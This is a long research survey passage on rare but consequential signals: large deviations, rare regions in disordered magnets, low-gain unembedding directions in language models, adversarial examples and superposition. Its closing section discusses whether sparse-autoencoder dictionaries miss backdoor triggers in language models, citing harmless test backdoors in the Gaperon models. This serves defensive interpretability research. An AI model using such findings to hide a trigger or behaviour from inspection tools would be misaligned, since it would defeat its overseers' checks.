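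where X is a single term and the angle brackets denote its average. The exponential gives large values of X great weight, so I(x) depends on the whole distribution of X. For small x, I(x) is close to x²/(2v), where v is the variance, and the bell curve is a good approximation. Further out, the variance is no longer enough.

The following terms all have mean 0 and variance 1. In each case, the average of 100 of them has a standard deviation of 0.1, so an average of 1 is ten standard deviations above the mean.

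| Distribution of each term | Rate I(1) | Probability that the average of 100 reaches 1 |
|---|---|---|
| +1 or −1, equally likely | 0.69 | 8 × 10⁻³¹ |
| Bell curve | 0.50 | 8 × 10⁻²⁴ |
| Exponential waiting time, minus its mean | 0.31 | 2 × 10⁻¹⁵ |

The three cases have the same means and variances, but the probabilities differ by a factor of more than 10¹⁵.

According to the theory, in these examples the unlikely average nearly always comes from many terms being somewhat larger than usual. If large values of X are more common than any exponential distribution allows, the average of exp(θX) is infinite for every positive θ, and the formula gives no useful rate. An extreme average then typically comes from a single very large term.

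### Rare regions in disordered magnets

Whether rare events matter depends on both their probability and their effects, and disordered magnets show how the two compete. If some of a magnet's atoms are missing at random, the gaps weaken the magnet and lower its critical temperature. By chance, some regions have no gaps, and below the pure material's critical temperature their spins lock together even while the magnet as a whole is disordered. In 1969, the physicist Robert Griffiths proved that such regions affect the free energy throughout the range between the two critical temperatures.

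If a fifth of the atoms are missing, the probability that a given region of 100 sites is complete is 0.8¹⁰⁰, or about 2 × 10⁻¹⁰. More generally, the probability for a region of V sites is exp(−cV), with c about 0.22 in this case. A sample with 10²³ sites should still contain trillions of complete 100-site regions, but their number alone doesn't make them important.

In *Disorder in quantum many-body systems*, Vojta (2018) multiplies the probability of a region by its contribution. In an ordinary magnet at a positive temperature, a locked region contributes to the susceptibility in proportion to V². The product V² × exp(−cV) peaks at about nine sites and is around five million times smaller at 100 sites. Large regions therefore contribute little, and Vojta considers their effect on such quantities probably too small to observe.

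Other observables of the same magnet do depend on the rare regions. Reversing one of these locked regions means pushing a boundary across it, and the time this takes grows exponentially with the boundary's area. As *Phases and phase transitions in disordered quantum systems* (2013) explains, the rare regions therefore dominate the magnet's behaviour at long times. An experimenter could reasonably ignore them when measuring only the susceptibility, but not when measuring how the magnet relaxes.

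In some quantum magnets near absolute zero, by contrast, the response of a region to a weak field can grow as exp(aV), where a depends on the strengths of the quantum fluctuations and the interactions. This growth can offset the exponential rarity, and if a is larger than c, the susceptibility diverges as the temperature falls to zero even though the magnet as a whole remains disordered. Vojta's most convincing experimental example is an alloy of nickel and vanadium. Pure nickel is magnetic up to 627 K, but adding between 11% and 12% vanadium is enough to destroy the magnetism even at the lowest temperatures. Just above that concentration, experimenters found the power-law behaviour that theorists had predicted for rare regions.

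The Harris criterion, a common test of whether disorder matters, can miss the effects of rare regions. It is based on how much the local critical temperature varies between blocks of the magnet as large as the correlation length. By the central limit theorem, this variation shrinks in inverse proportion to the square root of the block's volume. If it shrinks faster than the distance to the critical point, which happens when dν > 2, the disorder is classed as irrelevant. The criterion is in effect a test of variance. Vojta describes a class of transitions that pass it and have the critical exponents of a pure magnet, but still show strong, power-law effects of rare regions. Researchers have found such behaviour at one transition in a system out of equilibrium.

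The effects of these regions come from the far tail of the disorder's distribution, which can have large consequences even while the disorder's typical strength shrinks to zero. This differs from Fisher's dangerously irrelevant variable because the argument doesn't involve dividing by the strength of the disorder.

### What each case required

None of these answers came from a better ranking of details by size. To correct the magnetisation exponent, Fisher needed to know how the magnetisation depends on u. Measuring how fast u shrinks would not have revealed the factor of u^(−1/2), and neither would testing more identical magnets, because they all have the same u. An experimenter would have to vary u and measure the magnetisation.

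Fracture calls for nearly the opposite approach. Varying the strength of a typical link reveals very little, so an engineer needs either a great many specimens or a model of how cracks form, interact and join. For disordered magnets, physicists had to choose an observable and calculate whether, as regions get larger, their contribution to it grows as fast as their probability falls.

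## Can the directions a network amplifies least decide what it predicts?

People who compress neural networks routinely test criteria for relevance, because they have to delete part of a model and still have it work. One standard method ranks directions by how much a layer amplifies them and deletes the ones it amplifies least. But at the last step of a language model, the least amplified directions strongly influence which word the model predicts next.

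### Singular values and low-rank compression

Most of a network's weights form matrices, each of which turns one list of numbers into another. Any matrix W is a sum of simple pieces:

W = σ₁a₁v₁ᵀ + σ₂a₂v₂ᵀ + …

The v's are input directions and the a's are output directions, and the directions within each set are at right angles to one another. An input of length 1 along vᵢ produces an output of length σᵢ along aᵢ. This σᵢ is the gain of direction vᵢ and is called a singular value. Singular values are usually listed from largest to smallest. Finding these directions and their gains is called singular value decomposition (SVD).

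Low-rank compression keeps the first k pieces, which have the largest singular values. A 4,096 × 4,096 matrix contains 16.8 million numbers, while storing 1,000 of its pieces takes about 8.2 million. Carl Eckart and Gale Young showed in a 1936 paper that no other matrix made of k pieces is closer to W than this one, if closeness is measured by the sum of squared differences between entries. For the compressed matrix, that sum equals the sum of the squares of the dropped singular values.

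This ignores the inputs the matrix actually receives. *SVD-LLM* (Wang, Zheng and colleagues, 2024) instead measures the error as ‖WX − W′X‖, where X is a sample of activations and W′ is the compressed matrix. In one small example from the paper, dropping a singular value of 0.1 causes an error of 1.1, while dropping one of 0.9 causes an error of 0.7, because the inputs are much larger along the first direction. The method therefore rescales the inputs so that they vary equally in every direction, a step known as whitening, before decomposing the matrix. Dropping the smallest singular values then causes the smallest errors.

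The difference is enormous in practice. Plain SVD with 20% fewer parameters raised the perplexity of LLaMA-7B on Wikipedia text from 5.68 to 20,061, while the whitened version raised it to 7.94. (This is a harsher test than it sounds, since saving 20% on a square matrix means dropping 60% of its singular values.)

Whitening accounts for a layer's inputs, but the error still measures only how far the layer's output moves, not what the network does with that output. According to *SVD-LLM V2* (2025), existing methods that compress language models with SVD after training are all designed to reduce this distance.

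### Two ways to measure a change

The last matrix in a language model, the unembedding, turns the final hidden state into a score, or logit, for each token (a word or word fragment) in the vocabulary. The softmax function then converts the logits into probabilities. Adding the same amount to every logit doesn't change the probabilities, so the prediction depends only on differences between logits, mainly those among the few plausible tokens.

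Xu (2026), in *The Smallest Singular Directions of the Unembedding Matter Disproportionately for Next-Token Prediction*, gives the example "She poured the milk into the ___", where "cup" and "glass" are both likely. Raising both logits equally doesn't change which word is more likely, but a much smaller change in the difference between them can.

Xu therefore compares two measures. Let V be the number of tokens in the vocabulary, pₜ the probability of token t, and δₜ the change in its logit. Both sums below run over all pairs of tokens t and s.

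| | Logit distance D | Fisher term F |
|---|---|---|
| Formula | (1/V) Σ (δₜ − δₛ)² | ½ Σ pₜpₛ(δₜ − δₛ)² |
| "Cup" rises by ε, "glass" falls by ε | 2ε² | ε²/2 |
| The same change to two one-in-a-million tokens | 2ε² | 0.000001ε² |

For the middle row, suppose "cup" and "glass" each have probability ½. Their difference changes by 2ε, so the pair contributes ½ × ½ × ½ × (2ε)² = ε²/2 to F, and no other pair contributes. In D, the pair contributes 4ε², and each of the other V − 2 tokens contributes ε² when paired with "cup" and ε² when paired with "glass". The total is 2Vε², and dividing by V gives 2ε².

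The logit distance counts every pair equally. A vocabulary of 50,000 tokens has more than a billion pairs, nearly all of them between implausible tokens. The Fisher term weights each pair by the product of its probabilities, so it is close to zero when the change affects only improbable tokens. For small changes it approximates the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between the old prediction and the new one, which Xu calls the prediction change. (Pruning methods use Fisher information in a similar way, but for changes to weights.)

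A direction can therefore have a low gain and still matter. Suppose one direction moves each of 50,000 logits up or down by 0.1, and another raises the "cup" logit by 1, lowers the "glass" logit by 1 and leaves the rest unchanged. The squared singular value is the sum of the squared movements, so SVD ranks the first direction, with a gain of about 22, far above the second, with a gain of about 1.4. But the second changes the difference between the "cup" and "glass" logits by 2, while the first changes it by at most 0.2.

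### Equal lengths, unequal consequences

Xu tested whether ten open-weight models have directions like this: seven Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, Llama-3.1-8B, and two Qwen3 models. Xu ran each model on 1,536 passages of web text, each 128 tokens long, to predict the next token. Xu sorted the singular directions of the unembedding into twenty equal bands by singular value. The bottom band contains the 5% with the smallest values, which is between 26 and 205 directions depending on the model. Interpretability researchers have described directions like these as an effective null space, meaning that a network can write to them while barely changing the logits.

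For each of 1,024 passages, Xu replaced the bottom-band part of the final hidden state with its average over the other 512 passages. For comparison, Xu did the same in eight random subspaces of the same dimension, rescaling each random change to the length of the bottom-band change for that passage.

In every model, the bottom-band changes moved the logits less than the random changes did, as their low gain implies. But on average they changed the prediction and increased the loss several times as much. In Qwen3-8B, for instance, the prediction change was 3.5 times as large. The bottom-band changes altered the most probable token in 25–48% of passages, depending on the model, compared with 10–29% for the random changes.

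The consequence spectrum shows where this happens. For each band, Xu divides F by D, then divides the result by the same ratio for random changes. A value of 1 means that the band's changes affect the prediction as much as random ones do, per unit of logit distance. For a single direction, F and D are both proportional to the square of the singular value, so it cancels out and a low gain alone can't produce a high value. Over most of the spectrum, the value is between about 0.5 and 2. It rises steeply over the last few bands and is highest in the bottom band in all ten models. In one run, the bottom band's values were between 12 and 38.

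The singular value is a reasonable guide to how much most directions matter, and those with the highest gain matter a great deal. In nine of the ten models, removing the top band raised the loss at least as much as removing the bottom band. The top band affects the loss by moving the logits a long way, while the bottom band hardly moves them.

Xu then varied the conditions, using shorter stretches of web text, computer code at three lengths, and instruction-tuned versions of two models. The consequence spectrum peaked in the bottom band in all 56 combinations of model, condition and position in the text. The result of the comparison at equal length held in all but one, Qwen3-8B at the eighth token of code.

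### Why the effect falls on a few passages

These averages hide a lot of variation. In the median passage, the bottom-band change raised the loss by about as much as the random changes did. The tenth of passages with the largest excess accounted for 63–115% of the total excess. (It can be more than 100% because the excess over the remaining passages can add up to less than zero.)

The affected passages are mostly those in which the two leading candidates differ along the bottom band. Each token has its own vector in the unembedding, and Xu measured how much of the difference between the two leading tokens' vectors lay in the band. In most conditions this share was several times the 5% expected by chance, and the excess loss appeared only among passages with an above-chance share. The high share is mostly a general property of frequent tokens. Random pairs of tokens drawn according to how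 often the model predicts them already had 7 to 11 times the share of pairs drawn uniformly from the vocabulary, and the share for the actual leading candidates was higher by a further factor of 1.3 to 1.6.

A swap experiment supports this explanation. Xu replaced the bottom-band part of one passage's hidden state with that of a second passage, chosen because its top token was the first passage's runner-up. The runner-up became the prediction in 48–66% of cases, compared with 22–40% for random replacements of the same length. When Xu raised the softmax temperature to 8, which spreads the probability over many more tokens, the bottom-band changes affected the prediction less than random ones, as the formulas suggest they should.

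### What truncation costs

Compression directly tests the standard ranking of directions by singular value. Xu removed 5%, 10% and 20% of the unembedding's directions without retraining, choosing either those with the smallest singular values or a random set. Removing those with the smallest singular values raised the loss more than random removal did, in every model and at every level. At 20%, the additional loss was between 0.11 and 1.24, and an increase of 1.24 multiplies perplexity by about 3.5.

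Xu also ranked the same directions by the expected Fisher term of removing each one, calculated once on a sample of text. At 20% removal, this raised the loss by 0.07–0.28 less than random removal did. At most 27% of the directions it removed were also removed under the standard ranking. A whitened truncation adapted from Wang and colleagues' method did better still in most models, although it minimizes a distance. Whitening accounts for how much the hidden state varies along each direction, which was enough to keep part of the bottom bands. The fault therefore lies in ranking by gain alone, and a criterion can avoid it without measuring the prediction directly.

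Other studies have found that removing these directions does little harm. The HARP paper, which presents a method for detecting hallucinations, found that the top-ranked tokens mostly kept their places, and another study found task accuracy largely unchanged after removing the smallest 5–15% of singular values. But when Xu repeated HARP's removal on Llama-3.1-8B, the top token stayed first in only 47% of passages, against 68% for random removals of the same length. Xu's prompts and scoring differed from HARP's, which may explain part of the disagreement. Task accuracy can also stay the same while many individual predictions change.

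### Small singular values inside the network

Earlier evidence came from matrices deeper in the network. In *Small Singular Values Matter*, Staats, Thamm and Rosenow (2024) divided the singular values of each matrix in a 410-million-parameter Pythia model into deciles by size. They set one decile to zero in every matrix of a given type and measured the rise in perplexity on text from books. Removing the largest decile always raised perplexity substantially. But in two types of matrix, the up and down projections of the feed-forward layers, removing the smallest decile raised perplexity more than removing one from the middle.

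Staats and colleagues also fine-tuned BERT, an older language model, to answer yes-or-no questions. When they removed the smallest singular values before fine-tuning, accuracy hardly changed. When they removed them after fine-tuning, accuracy fell sharply. They conclude that small singular values become important mainly through fine-tuning, which would explain why one earlier group found them essential and another improved a model by removing them. However, fine-tuning after the removal could also repair the damage, and the experiment doesn't separate this explanation from theirs.

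The later, published version of *Small Singular Values Matter* reports that, after fine-tuning, the smallest decile of singular values can be the third most influential. It also adds a mathematical model of how directions with small singular values can carry more information than directions with larger ones.

Staats and colleagues found that some low-gain directions line up with the main directions in which the activations vary. Removing such a direction can alter a layer's output considerably, simply because the activations are large along it. Xu's experiment rules out this explanation at the unembedding by comparing changes of equal length. Nobody has yet run the same comparison on the matrices inside the network, where later layers can amplify or cancel a change.

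Luan, Xu and Xu (2026), in *Spectral Smoothing and Spiking Perturbations Reconfigure Capability Profiles and Selective Task Performance*, changed the singular values without removing any directions. In the up and down projections of five Llama and Qwen models, they replaced each singular value σ with

g × (σ/g)^(1+α)

where g is the geometric mean of the matrix's singular values. A negative α brings the values closer together. At α = −0.15, one that was ten times the mean falls to about seven times, and one that was a tenth of the mean rises to about 0.14.

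Large positive values of α, which weaken the low-gain directions further, tended to harm language understanding and deduction. At α = −0.15, Llama 3.1 8B's score on a test of school mathematics rose from 32% to 55% when it had to answer without writing out its reasoning. This was the highest score among nine settings compared on that same test, so it probably overstates the benefit. On a harder mathematics test with written reasoning, no setting improved on the original model. The intervention changes the large and small singular values together, so it can't show which of them caused an effect.

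### Low gain is different from low variance

A direction's gain depends only on the weights of the next matrix, while its variance also depends on the data, so a direction can be low in one but not the other.

Xu's bottom band has low gain but not low variance. In the two layers before the final hidden state, it contained 5% of the directions but held on average 7.5% to 33% of the variance. PCA on the activations would probably keep some of the directions that truncation by singular value removes first. Xu's result therefore isn't evidence about low-variance directions, such as the smallest principal components of image data or the direction of a backdoor trigger that almost never appears.

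High variance doesn't explain the result either. When Xu ran the same comparison on the highest-variance subspace of the same size, the prediction change per unit of logit distance was only 0.4 to 2.5 times the random value.

Salfati's compression of GPT-2 tested variance rather than gain, by removing the directions with the least variance. In a larger model, Mistral 7B, Salfati compared the 128 directions of highest variance halfway through the network with the 128 that best predicted the final layer's output. The two sets overlapped by 4%, while two random sets of that size would overlap by about 3%. Variance and gain can both be poor guides to what a model predicts, for different reasons.

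### No safety behaviour located yet

Xu measured how much truncation harmed ordinary prediction on web text and code. The harm was large enough that anyone who checked the average loss afterwards would notice it. The experiments show that distance is a poor criterion even for preserving normal performance, which is a different problem from a hidden behaviour that barely changes the average loss.

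The mechanism could matter for safety if a model's first word determines whether it refuses a request and the leading candidates for that word are close together. But Xu didn't measure refusals, and ran the instruction-tuned models on plain text, without the chat format they use as assistants. Luan and colleagues used another language model to score responses to 100 harmful requests, but treat the results as exploratory.

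Staats and colleagues warn that pruning small singular values from an aligned model could erase its alignment. They infer this from BERT's loss of accuracy on yes-or-no questions and didn't test an aligned model. The abstract of the published version omits the warning. *Rank Measures of Fine-Tuning Updates Need a Noise Baseline* (2026) urges caution about a related step, inferring from statistics of a model's weights that its alignment is shallow or deep. A direct test would remove the low-gain directions from one copy of a model trained to refuse harmful requests and random directions from another, keep the two changes equal in length, and compare how often each copy still refuses.

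## What do adversarial examples show about faint features?

Xu's experiments concerned low-gain directions. The best evidence about low-variance directions comes from adversarial examples, a weakness of image classifiers that researchers have been trying to explain since 2013. An adversarial example is an input that someone has altered very slightly to make a network misclassify it, although a person would still classify it correctly. For example, a network may label a photograph of a cat "guacamole" after a change too small for a person to notice. The attacker looks for a change δ, no larger than some budget ε, that makes the network label x + δ differently from x. The usual method repeatedly takes a small step in the direction that raises the network's loss fastest and scales the total change back whenever it exceeds the budget.

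### How tiny changes add up

Consider a classifier that multiplies each of 10,000 inputs by a weight of +1/100 or −1/100 and adds up the results. An attacker who knows the weights can move every input by 0.01, up where the weight is positive and down where it is negative. The output then changes by

10,000 × 0.01 × 1/100 = 1

If the signs of the 10,000 changes are random instead, most contributions cancel and the output typically moves by about 0.01. A test with random noise of the same size would therefore underestimate the attack's effect by a factor of 100.

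Suppose ordinary data have a standard deviation of only 0.01 along this direction. The direction would rank near the bottom of most PCA lists, but the attacker can move an input a hundred standard deviations along it without changing any number in the input by more than 0.01.

Ian Goodfellow and colleagues proposed an explanation of this kind in 2015. It is incomplete because many linear classifiers resist such attacks. A shift of 1 matters only if the classifier's ordinary outputs are about that size or smaller, so we still need to know why trained networks rely on directions along which the data vary so little.

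### Useful features that do not survive an attack

Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, argued that networks use these directions because they help with the task. In a two-class problem with labels y = +1 and y = −1, a feature is any function f that turns an input into a number. As Goh (2019) explains in *Two Examples of Useful, Non-Robust Features*, each feature has a mean of zero and a variance of one. A feature is useful if it correlates with the label:

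average of y·f(x) ≥ ρ, for some ρ > 0

It is robustly useful if the correlation survives the worst change the attacker can make to each input:

average of [minimum over allowed δ of y·f(x + δ)] ≥ γ, for some γ > 0

A useful, non-robust feature meets the first condition, but doesn't meet the second even with γ = 0.

Setting every variance to one hides how faint a feature is in the original data, but for linear features, faintness and robustness are closely connected. If the data have standard deviation σ along a direction, the scaled feature is the position along that direction divided by σ. An attacker with budget ε can lower y·f(x) by ε/σ on every input, so the worst-case correlation is ρ − ε/σ. Since ρ can't exceed 1, no direction with σ below ε can be robustly useful. With a budget of 0.1, a feature with σ = 10 and a correlation of 0.5 loses only 0.01. One with σ = 0.05 and a correlation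 of 0.9 falls to −1.1, so the attacker can make it point strongly to the wrong class.

Ilyas and colleagues supported their argument with an experiment on relabelled images. Shamir, Melamed and BenShmuel (2021), in *The Dimpled Manifold Model of Adversarial Examples in Machine Learning*, describe a simplified version with two classes, cats and guacamoles:

1. Train a network on ordinary images with correct labels.
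2. Use it to alter each cat image slightly until the network labels it "guacamole", and each guacamole image until the network labels it "cat".
3. Train a new network from scratch on the altered images only, with these visibly wrong labels.
4. Test the new network on ordinary images.

The second network never saw a cat-like image labeled "cat", yet it classified a significant fraction of ordinary cat images correctly. If the alterations had been meaningless noise, the network could have learned only the wrong rule. Ilyas and colleagues concluded that the alterations contained real, predictive features of the target class that people don't notice. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features* (2023) notes that this would also explain why an attack designed for one network often fools another, since both networks may have learned the same features.

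One objection was that the alterations might also have added a little of the target class's robust features, and the second network could have learned from those. *Robust Feature Leakage* tested this by training linear classifiers on provably robust features alone. The experiment had two datasets, and the paper found no evidence of leakage in the one whose robust features pointed to the wrong class.

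Non-robust features don't account for every adversarial example. Ilyas and colleagues themselves mention that Preetum Nakkiran constructed some that don't use them. *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (2026) calls such examples "adversarial bugs" and describes them as blind spots specific to one set of weights.

### What 2% of the variance can predict

Any function counts as a feature under this definition. Prach and Lampert (2024), in *Intriguing Properties of Robust Classification*, consider the definition too general to reveal much about a dataset, and they tested principal components instead. They used CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour photographs in ten classes. Each photograph consists of 3,072 numbers, so there are 3,072 components.

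Prach and Lampert kept only some of the images' components and trained a new network on the result. They also trained networks whose output can never change by more than the input does. For these networks, they could certify that changing an image by a length of up to about 0.14 would not alter a given label (pixel values run from 0 to 1). Guessing would be right 10% of the time.

| Components kept | Share of variance | Ordinary test accuracy | Certified robust test accuracy |
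|---|---|---|---|
| 1–16 | 72% | 43% | 31% |
| 1–512 | 98% | 91% | 61% |
| 513–3,072 | 2% | 85% | 9% or less |
| 2,049–3,072 | 0.02% | 39% | none |
| 1–16 and 513–3,072 | 74% | 86% | 35% |
| All | 100% | 94% | 62% |

The components after the first 512 hold 2% of the variance, yet they support ordinary classification about twice as well as the first 16, which hold 72%. Even the last 1,024 give accuracy well above chance. Robust classification fails on both faint sets because images differ too little along these components. Two images from different classes can both have certified labels only if the distance between them is more than twice the attacker's budget.

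The faint components are also largely redundant for ordinary photographs, so an analyst who dropped them would lose little accuracy. The first 512 components alone reach 91%, three points below the full images. Prach and Lampert trained a separate network for each set of components, so their results show how much information the faint components contain, not how much a network trained on complete images relies on them.

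Prach and Lampert also constructed an artificial task in which relying on a faint feature is the only practical way to learn. Each input has many coordinates equal to +1 or −1 and one coordinate equal to +δ or −δ, where δ is tiny. The sign of the tiny coordinate always gives the label. The large coordinates also determine the label, but only through an arbitrary table with an entry for every combination. A classifier that used the table would be accurate and robust. One that uses only the tiny coordinate is just as accurate, but an attacker can erase that coordinate's sign with a change of size δ.

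For 50,000 training examples, the proof uses 22 large coordinates, which have about 4.2 million combinations. The examples therefore cover at most 1.2% of the table. Averaged over all possible tables, any learning method's robust accuracy is below 51%, barely above chance. If δ is 0.01, the tiny coordinate holds about 0.0005% of the variance, and PCA would drop it first.

### Perturbations that leave the image surface

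Shamir and colleagues explain adversarial examples by the shape of the data. Natural images occupy a tiny part of the space of possible pixel values, often pictured as a curved surface, or manifold, with far fewer dimensions than the space itself. Training scores a network only on images from this surface. According to Shamir and colleagues, the boundary between two classes, such as cats and guacamole, first settles close to the surface and then develops shallow dimples, so that it passes just below the cat images and just above the guacamole images. A small change that moves an image straight off the surface is then enough to carry it across the boundary.

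This account can also explain the relabelled images. The altered images form a slightly shifted surface, and a network trained on it with the wrong labels learns nearly the same boundary as the first network. The experiment is therefore consistent with both explanations, which Shamir and colleagues regard as complementary.

To test their account, they used an autoencoder with 128 dimensions to approximate the surface near CIFAR-10 images of planes and cars. Attacks had to move an image 6.2 times as far when confined to this surface as when unrestricted, but only 1% further than unrestricted attacks when confined to the directions perpendicular to it.

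Much of this difference follows from the number of dimensions. A random vector in 3,072 dimensions has about a fifth of its length within any given set of 128, since √(128/3,072) is about 0.2. If a network is roughly linear over short distances and is most sensitive along a random direction, an attack confined to 128 dimensions should need to be about 4.9 times as long. The measured ratio was somewhat higher, at 6.2. On two other image collections it was lower than predicted, at 5.7 rather than 6.5 for ImageNet photographs and 3.6 rather than 7 for MNIST handwritten digits.

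The experiments therefore provide little evidence that attacks use off-surface directions more than expected by chance. But they show that training left the networks sensitive to thousands of directions in which natural images hardly vary, and that this sensitivity is enough for an attack to work.

### Interference between overlapping features

A third explanation concerns superposition, the overlap between feature directions in a network that represents more features than it has dimensions. Suppose the network reads feature j by projecting the activation h onto that feature's direction wⱼ. If all the directions have length 1, the result is

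wⱼ·h = fⱼ + sum over other features i of fᵢ(wⱼ·wᵢ)

The sum is interference from other features, and it is usually small on ordinary inputs because few features are active at once. But if 400 features each overlap with feature j by 0.05, an attacker who raises each of them by 0.05 raises the reading of feature j by 400 × 0.05 × 0.05 = 1. This is the same arithmetic as in the linear classifier, applied to features inside the network.

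Gorton and Lewis (2025), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, tested this in toy networks that compress 100 features into 20 dimensions and then reconstruct them. Making the features rarer increased superposition, and apart from one dip, vulnerability increased with it. Adversarial training, which mixes attacked inputs into the training data, reduced both. In ResNet18, a standard image classifier, sparse autoencoders reconstructed activations more accurately when the network had been adversarially trained, which Gorton and Lewis interpret as a sign of less superposition. In the last stage of the network, a strong attack raised the average number of active dictionary features from 126 to 351, while a weaker, one-step attack raised it only to 128. Nobody has a way to change superposition directly in a real network, so the ResNet18 results can't show that superposition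 causes the vulnerability.

Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition*, built toy networks that choose the class with the most evidence. When a network had as many internal dimensions as classes, 1,000 attempted attacks all failed. With fewer dimensions, attacks succeeded and closely matched the direction predicted from the overlaps, with a cosine similarity of 0.92 to 0.97. (The toy network is linear, so a gradient attack should find roughly this direction anyway. The failure of every attack without compression is stronger evidence.)

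The explanation worked less well in more realistic classifiers. When Stevinson and colleagues forced a vision transformer to represent CIFAR-10's ten classes in two dimensions, the overlaps predicted the pattern of attacks on it with a correlation of 0.89. With ten dimensions, the correlation fell to 0.16. They conclude that superposition is sufficient to create adversarial vulnerability but not necessary for it.

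### What adversarial training removes

If faint features make a network vulnerable, adversarial training should make the network drop them. *Why Does Robustness Reduce Superposition?* (Elimadi, 2026) tested this in the same kind of toy network, multiplying 30 of the 100 features by 6 and the other 70 by 0.2. The adversarially trained network dropped exactly the 70 faint features at all four levels of rarity tested. At two of those levels, a network with standard training kept all 100.

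This result connects two of the explanations. Adversarial training removes the non-robust features, leaving fewer to store and so reducing superposition. It also suggests the fall in superposition could be partly a by-product of robustness. But Elimadi designed the non-robust features to be faint, and the attacker's budget was at least about five times the size of a typical faint feature. The toy network shows how a worst-case objective affects faint features, but it doesn't show that the features a real network loses are faint.

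Larger networks don't always lose features under adversarial training. Bereska, Tzifa-Kratira and colleagues (2025), in *Superposition as Lossy Compression*, trained ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 and estimated the number of features in each layer from the activity of a sparse autoencoder. Adversarial training reduced the number by up to half in the early layers but increased it up to fourfold in the deep ones. When they narrowed the network to a quarter of its width, the increase disappeared. They propose that a network with spare capacity adds defensive features, while one with a hard task or little capacity has to shed features. This might reconcile their results with those of Gorton and Lewis, whose ResNet-18 had to distinguish the many classes of ImageNet.

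The difference may also come partly from how Bereska and colleagues count features. They weight each feature by its share of total activation, so faint and rare features contribute little. If all of Elimadi's features were active equally often, this method would count all 100 as about 41 and the 30 strong ones alone as 30, so losing the other 70 would lower the count by only about 11.

### Attacks also use the middle components

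If attacks simply exploited the faintest directions, they should concentrate in the last principal components of the data. In *On margin-based generalization prediction in deep neural networks*, Mouton (2024) found, for each of 12 networks, the smallest change to each of 10,000 images that altered the network's answer, then measured how much of that change lay along each principal component.

The top principal components, which together hold 70% of the variance, received about 1% of the change or less. The lowest components, which hold the last 1% of the variance, generally received 40–80%, but there are so many of them that most of any random noise would also fall there. The middle components hold the remaining 29% of the variance and received the most change per component. A PCA summary that keeps 99% of the variance would therefore capture a substantial part of a typical attack, while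 one that keeps 70% would miss nearly all of it.

Mouton also measured how far an image had to move along only the leading, highest-variance components before the network changed its answer. On average across eight sets of networks, this distance predicted which networks would do well on new images much better than the unrestricted distance did. Which components are worth keeping therefore depends on whether the aim is to predict accuracy on ordinary images or behaviour under attack.

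For CIFAR-10, a summary of the first 512 components is enough to classify ordinary photographs. But it describes an image and its altered copy identically if they differ only in the other 2,560 components, and a network that uses those components may label the two differently. Unlike a backdoor, this kind of attack needs no hidden trigger, because the faint signals are present in ordinary images. An attacker only has to push many of them in the right direction at once, which almost never happens by chance in the data used to fit the summary.

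## Do feature dictionaries trained on ordinary text miss backdoors?

In principle, training does not reward a sparse autoencoder for learning a feature for a backdoor's trigger if the trigger never appears in the training data. But tests on language models with known backdoors have found that autoencoders trained without the trigger can still learn features that respond to it, because backdoors partly reuse computations that the model needs for ordinary text. These features reveal little about how the trigger produces the behaviour, and researchers have so far found them only by running the model on prompts that contain the trigger.

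### How often dictionary features fire

A dictionary's training loss is an average over the data, so it favours common features over rare ones. Peter and Søgaard (2025), in *Empirical Evaluation of Progressive Coding for Sparse Autoencoders*, measured how often entries fire in practice. They trained dictionaries of about 16,000, 33,000 and 66,000 entries on activations from Gemma-2-2b, a small Google model, and ran them on 100,000 new tokens. When they ranked the entries by frequency, the middle of the list roughly followed a power law:

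frequency ∝ 1/rank^α, with α between 1.0 and 1.2

An entry ten times further down the list fired 10 to 16 times less often. Near the bottom, frequencies fell even faster. The training text contained 50 million tokens, so a feature that occurs once in a million tokens would have appeared only about 50 times.

Peter and Søgaard also shrank their dictionaries by deleting entries. Deleting those with the lowest mean squared activation did the least damage to the reconstruction. This criterion has the same bias as variance, so it deletes rare features early unless they are very strong. (Some researchers propose objectives that give rare, harmful events more weight.)

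In *Scaling Monosemanticity* (2024), Templeton, Conerly and colleagues at Anthropic trained much larger dictionaries on Claude 3 Sonnet and found that rarer concepts generally need a larger dictionary before they get a feature. Spare capacity did not solve this problem, since most of the 34 million entries in the largest dictionary never fired in a sample of 10 million tokens. These "dead" entries could even include a working feature for a backdoor trigger, because an entry that fires on one token in 100 million has a 90% chance of never firing in a sample of that size.

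The dictionaries contained features for dangerous topics, including backdoors in code. But a model can represent the idea of a backdoor without being backdoored itself, and Templeton and colleagues warn against reading too much into the existence of such features.

### Two kinds of dark matter

Chris Olah, writing in Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2024), suggested that features too rare for a dictionary to resolve could be a kind of "dark matter". A dictionary with 13 million features had entries for some of San Francisco's neighbourhoods, but Claude also had information about small coffee shops and street intersections there. If each neighbourhood has at least a hundred such places, the model should have at least a hundred times as many features, most of them correspondingly rarer. Olah thought these rare features might be the vast majority of all features, though less important because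 they are uncommon. That reasoning works for coffee shops, but a backdoor trigger can be rare and still matter for safety.

Engels, Smith and Tegmark (2024), in *Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders*, use "dark matter" differently, to mean the part of the activations' variance that a dictionary fails to reconstruct. This part can be large. The dictionaries for Claude 3 Sonnet left up to 35% of the variance unexplained.

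Engels and colleagues found that a linear function of the original activation predicted about half of this error vector, though the share ranged from 15% to 72% between dictionaries. Larger dictionaries mostly had high error on the same tokens as smaller ones. In the middle layers, with the number of active features per token held fixed, the part of the error that a linear function could not predict stayed roughly constant as dictionaries grew, so adding entries may never remove it.

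Unexplained variance is a poor measure of how many rare features a dictionary has missed. Engels and colleagues used about 247,000 activations, so a feature that occurs once in a million activations would probably not have appeared and would then have added nothing to the error. A large error may instead come from structure that is common but hard to express as a few active features.

### A harmless backdoor

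Researchers at Inria in Paris have studied what happens to an actual trigger in Gaperon, a family of English–French language models with 1, 8 and 24 billion parameters. Its makers built two harmless backdoors into the models. One three-word Latin phrase makes a model continue an English text in French, and another makes it switch to German. The triggers work up to 99% of the time. Because the researchers know the triggers and can identify the output language automatically, they can measure how well a dictionary captures the backdoor.

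Antoun, Kulumba and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Forensics*, trained dictionaries on 4 billion tokens of text. They used three versions of the text. The first matched the models' own training mixture, with about 0.02% triggered examples, the second was enriched to about 1%, and the third had none. The dictionaries covered the outputs of the attention layers, which move information between words; the outputs of the feed-forward layers, which process each position separately; and the residual stream, the running total to which every layer adds its output.

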